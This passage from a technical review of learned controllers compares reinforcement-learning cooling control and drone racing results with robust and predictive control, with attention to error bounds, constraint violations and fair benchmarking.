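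In their announcement, Gamble and Gao report that energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, even though engineers had deliberately restricted the controller to a narrow operating range. Savings are measured against performance before the learned controller took over, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the increase unless the baseline allows for them. Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe but don't report the number of violations or any test of the confidence estimates.

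More detail came four years later, when Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, described tests of a similar algorithm at two other sites. One site was a cooling plant on a university campus. The other was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller chose 12 settings every five minutes, based on 50 measurements. An ensemble of neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits, such as temperatures and flow rates. From about 100,000 candidate actions, the controller kept only those for which

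predicted value + α·(ensemble standard deviation) ≤ limit.

It then usually chose the remaining action with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and a similar penalty for uncertainty. Sometimes it favoured more uncertain actions to learn from them.

This is constraint tightening with an ensemble. But, as in the robot model that Singh tested, the networks' disagreement may be much smaller than their actual error. Luo and colleagues claim only that the controller respects the 24 limits if its predictions are correct. They found it impossible to guarantee limits on future measurements, and the building managers accepted a small number of violations. The controller could guarantee another 59 limits because they applied to the commands themselves and could be checked without a model.

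Each test lasted three months. The learned controller and the existing rule-based one alternated daily so that both faced similar weather, and the researchers discarded the first two hours of data after each switch. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports savings of 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. The learned controller kept the measured quantities within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based one. Some limits were too tight for either controller, and the researchers relaxed them with help from Trane Technologies, which supplied the building management system.

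The experiment also shows how poor excitation causes trouble in practice. The historical data came from the rule-based controller, which had used many of the same settings throughout. Networks trained on these data often ignored the settings and predicted from the measured state alone. Their prediction error looked acceptable because the settings hardly varied in the test data either, but the controller needed predictions of what would happen if it changed them.

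The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model. For example, they moved a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with what cooling engineers expected. They also redesigned the networks and favored data from the learned controller, which had tried a wider range of settings but produced only about 300 samples a day.

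The plants also changed during the tests. Heat exchangers gradually lose efficiency as dirt and mineral deposits build up, then regain it at once when cleaned. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump when someone recalibrates the sensors. The researchers retrained the networks every day to keep up with these changes. With so many changing conditions and only three months at each site, they couldn't test how much each safeguard contributed.

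The published evidence for learned cooling control is useful but thin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes Luo and colleagues' work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The survey doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning. However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their own reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a newer deployment by Zhan and colleagues, whose controller learned offline from recorded data. In 2025 they reported savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre. The same paper notes that other researchers criticised Google's 2016 figure of 40% because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

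*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulation benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, sets out a more gradual route to deployment. Operators would first train a controller in simulation and build guardrails that block dangerous commands. They would then test it on a small physical cooling system, and next in *shadow mode*, where the controller receives live data from a real data centre but its commands are only logged. Finally, the controller would take over in stages. Shadow mode is safe and can expose obviously bad commands, but because those commands are never carried out, it can't show whether the model's errors would grow once the controller started to change the temperatures it measures.

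### Training in randomised simulators

The strongest case against explicit error bounds comes from reinforcement learning in simulation. A controller can practise millions of times without damaging anything before engineers install it on the real machine. Because the simulator is never exact, engineers often vary quantities such as drag or motor strength between simulated runs, a form of domain randomisation.

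The range of simulated values implicitly allows for model error. In the running example, it serves as an error bound if the designer simulates systems with values of a spread evenly between 1.0 and 1.4. The controller u = −0.5x keeps all of these systems within the limit of 1, and therefore also the true system, where a = 1.2.

Training minimises an average loss, so the resulting controller may use smaller inputs but leave a few simulated systems unsafe. With u = −0.35x, one simulated system in eight is unstable. If each training run starts at 0.1 and lasts 20 steps, the state rarely has time to reach the limit, and well under 1% of runs exceed it. On a real machine with a = 1.4, the same controller would multiply the state by 1.05 at every step, so any long enough run would exceed the limit.

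Randomisation can't certify anything about values outside the simulated range. At a = 1.55, even u = −0.5x is unstable. It also doesn't help with effects that the simulator leaves out, unless the variation in other quantities happens to compensate for them. Schoellig and colleagues list model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a controller without fitting a model of the dynamics, as having no intrinsic guarantee. They also note that it is hard to predict how much randomisation will reduce performance.

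### Racing drones

These objections are theoretical, and the results on real drones are impressive. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three controllers that had to fly a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible:

- *Trajectory tracking* computes the fastest possible flight in advance, and a predictive controller follows it.
- *Contouring control* follows a path but adjusts its timing during the flight.
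- The third controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to make progress towards the next gate.

All three controllers used the same simple drone model. For the network, the researchers could also randomise drag and the thrust produced by each command. The table shows the share of successful flights. In simulation, each controller started from 50 different positions.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
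|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, varied thrust and drag | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

The network also had the best average lap time on the real drone, 5.35 seconds compared with 5.54 for contouring control. This is strong evidence that a controller without an error bound can handle model error better than a predictive controller that assumes its model is accurate.

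This result is much weaker evidence against robust control, because neither competing method planned with a margin derived from an error bound. The fastest possible flight uses full thrust, leaving none to correct deviations. In earlier work on the same track, other researchers tightened the thrust constraint by a margin set by hand, so that the planned thrust stayed below what the drone could deliver. Every flight then succeeded, but the lap took 6.12 seconds, about 14% longer than the network's average. A margin based on measured model error might be smaller, but Song and colleagues did not test one.

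Their other experiments suggest that randomisation was not the main reason for the network's success. A network trained to follow the precomputed flight did so less accurately than predictive control, and both did badly in the realistic simulator. A network trained to make progress towards the gates passed all of them in that simulator, even though it was trained without randomisation. It flew closer to the middle of each gate, which left more room for error. The training objective had in effect taught it to keep a safety margin without anyone specifying the margin's size.

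Song and colleagues then flew the reinforcement learning controller on a more powerful drone, which reached 108 kilometres per hour. It completed all 15 laps, in five flights of three laps each, even though one flight used an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply. If the laps were independent, this result couldn't exclude a failure rate of 18% per lap at 95% confidence. Laps in the same flight share a battery and other conditions, so it may be better to count flights, and five flights without a failure can't exclude a failure rate of 45% per flight at the same confidence level.

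The comparison in the table also shows why simulations without failures are weak evidence of real failure rates. If the 50 successful runs in the realistic simulator had been real flights, they would have excluded any failure rate above 6%, but the real drone's failure rate was 15%.

### Correcting the simulator with real data

To train the racing drone Swift, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) measured how their simulator differed from reality instead of randomising its dynamics (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). They first trained a controller in simulation, then flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They used data from these flights to build two models of the simulator's error.

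The drone estimates its own position, speed and orientation from a camera and motion sensors. The researchers modeled the errors in these estimates with Gaussian processes. To correct the simulated dynamics, they looked up the five most similar recorded moments and averaged the differences between real and simulated acceleration. They added both corrections to the simulator and continued training the controller in it. The Gaussian processes supplied many plausible patterns of estimation error, so the controller learned to cope with all of these instead of a single best guess.

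The autonomous drone Swift raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. It lost four races by hitting a gate, four by colliding with the opponent and two by being slower. Four losses to gate collisions in 25 races are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 36%. Such a rate may be acceptable in a sport where pilots take risks to win. The controller balanced a penalty for crashing against speed, and it could not fly more carefully when it was ahead.

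In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a controller trained with domain randomisation. Like a predictive controller that followed a precomputed flight, it failed to complete a lap when the test included more realistic dynamics or noisy position estimates. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because only Swift had used real data. When they gave the other controllers the same model of the estimation errors, all of them improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

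This contrasts with the success of Song and colleagues' controller, even though several of the same researchers worked on both papers. The drones, tracks and training differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that training with domain randomisation is weak evidence of safety unless one knows which quantities the engineers varied, and by how much. Swift's success also supports a central idea of data-driven control, that a small amount of real data from the right conditions can correct much of a model's error. Its designers used the data to improve performance and did not try to prove a limit on the remaining error.

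### Fairer comparisons

Comparisons between learned and conventional controllers often give the learned one an unfair advantage. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined this for drones that follow a path. The conventional controller was a *geometric controller*, which calculates the acceleration needed to correct the drone's position and then the tilt needed to produce that acceleration. Four earlier papers on reinforcement learning had included such a controller, but none had tuned it for the objective used to train the learned one. Some had also tuned it only for hovering, or had not given it the upcoming path.

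Kunapuli and colleagues compared a reinforcement learning controller with a geometric one, giving both the same objective, the same training paths and the same information about the path ahead. They tuned the geometric controller's eight settings with an automatic search. The gap between the two controllers was much smaller than earlier papers had reported. The learned controller recovered faster from a disturbance, while the geometric controller had a smaller error once it settled. The learned controller was therefore better for agile flight and the geometric one for slower tasks. The comparison measured accuracy rather than safety, and neither controller had a bound on its model error.

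*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, found a similar gap in comparisons across many applications. Most researchers with a good model found predictive control better, though the difference in cost was sometimes below 4%. Some found reinforcement learning better when the model was poor, but they had not tried robust control, which is designed to handle model error.

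The most relevant experiment would compare a robust controller and a reinforcement learning controller on the same machine, with the same data, and count violations over many runs. None of the drone comparisons above did this. In 2021, Brunke and colleagues called for realistic benchmarks that include both approaches, and released a simulated one. Five years later, Schoellig and colleagues still list benchmarks among the field's needs. They recommend comparing performance, robustness, safety, computing time, and the amount of data and prior knowledge required. Each approach would do better on some of these measures. A robust controller may need only a few minutes of data but rely on a noise limit that nobody can verify. A reinforcement learning controller may need no noise limit but require an accurate simulator and 100 million simulated steps, as Swift did.

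### When the code departs from the proof

A successful hardware test supports a theorem only if the machine runs the algorithm in the theorem, and often it runs only a similar one. The SafeOpt implementations that Fiedler and colleagues examined replaced the proven width of the error band with a fixed number. The Crazyflie's Gaussian processes learned from a simulator. Luo and colleagues added rules of thumb to reduce violations and adjusted the limits during the experiment. Such changes are often sensible and may well make the machine safer, but the proof no longer applies to it.

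Readers can check for these changes most easily if the researchers publish their code. Schoellig and colleagues found released code for 38 of the 182 papers in their conference series, or 21%. They searched each abstract for links, and GitHub for projects whose description cited the paper's preprint number. This method can miss code mentioned only in a footnote, such as the code for Tokmak and colleagues' pendulum algorithm, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. Even so, for most of these papers an outsider would have to ask the researchers which noise limit, error bound or safety check the machine actually used.
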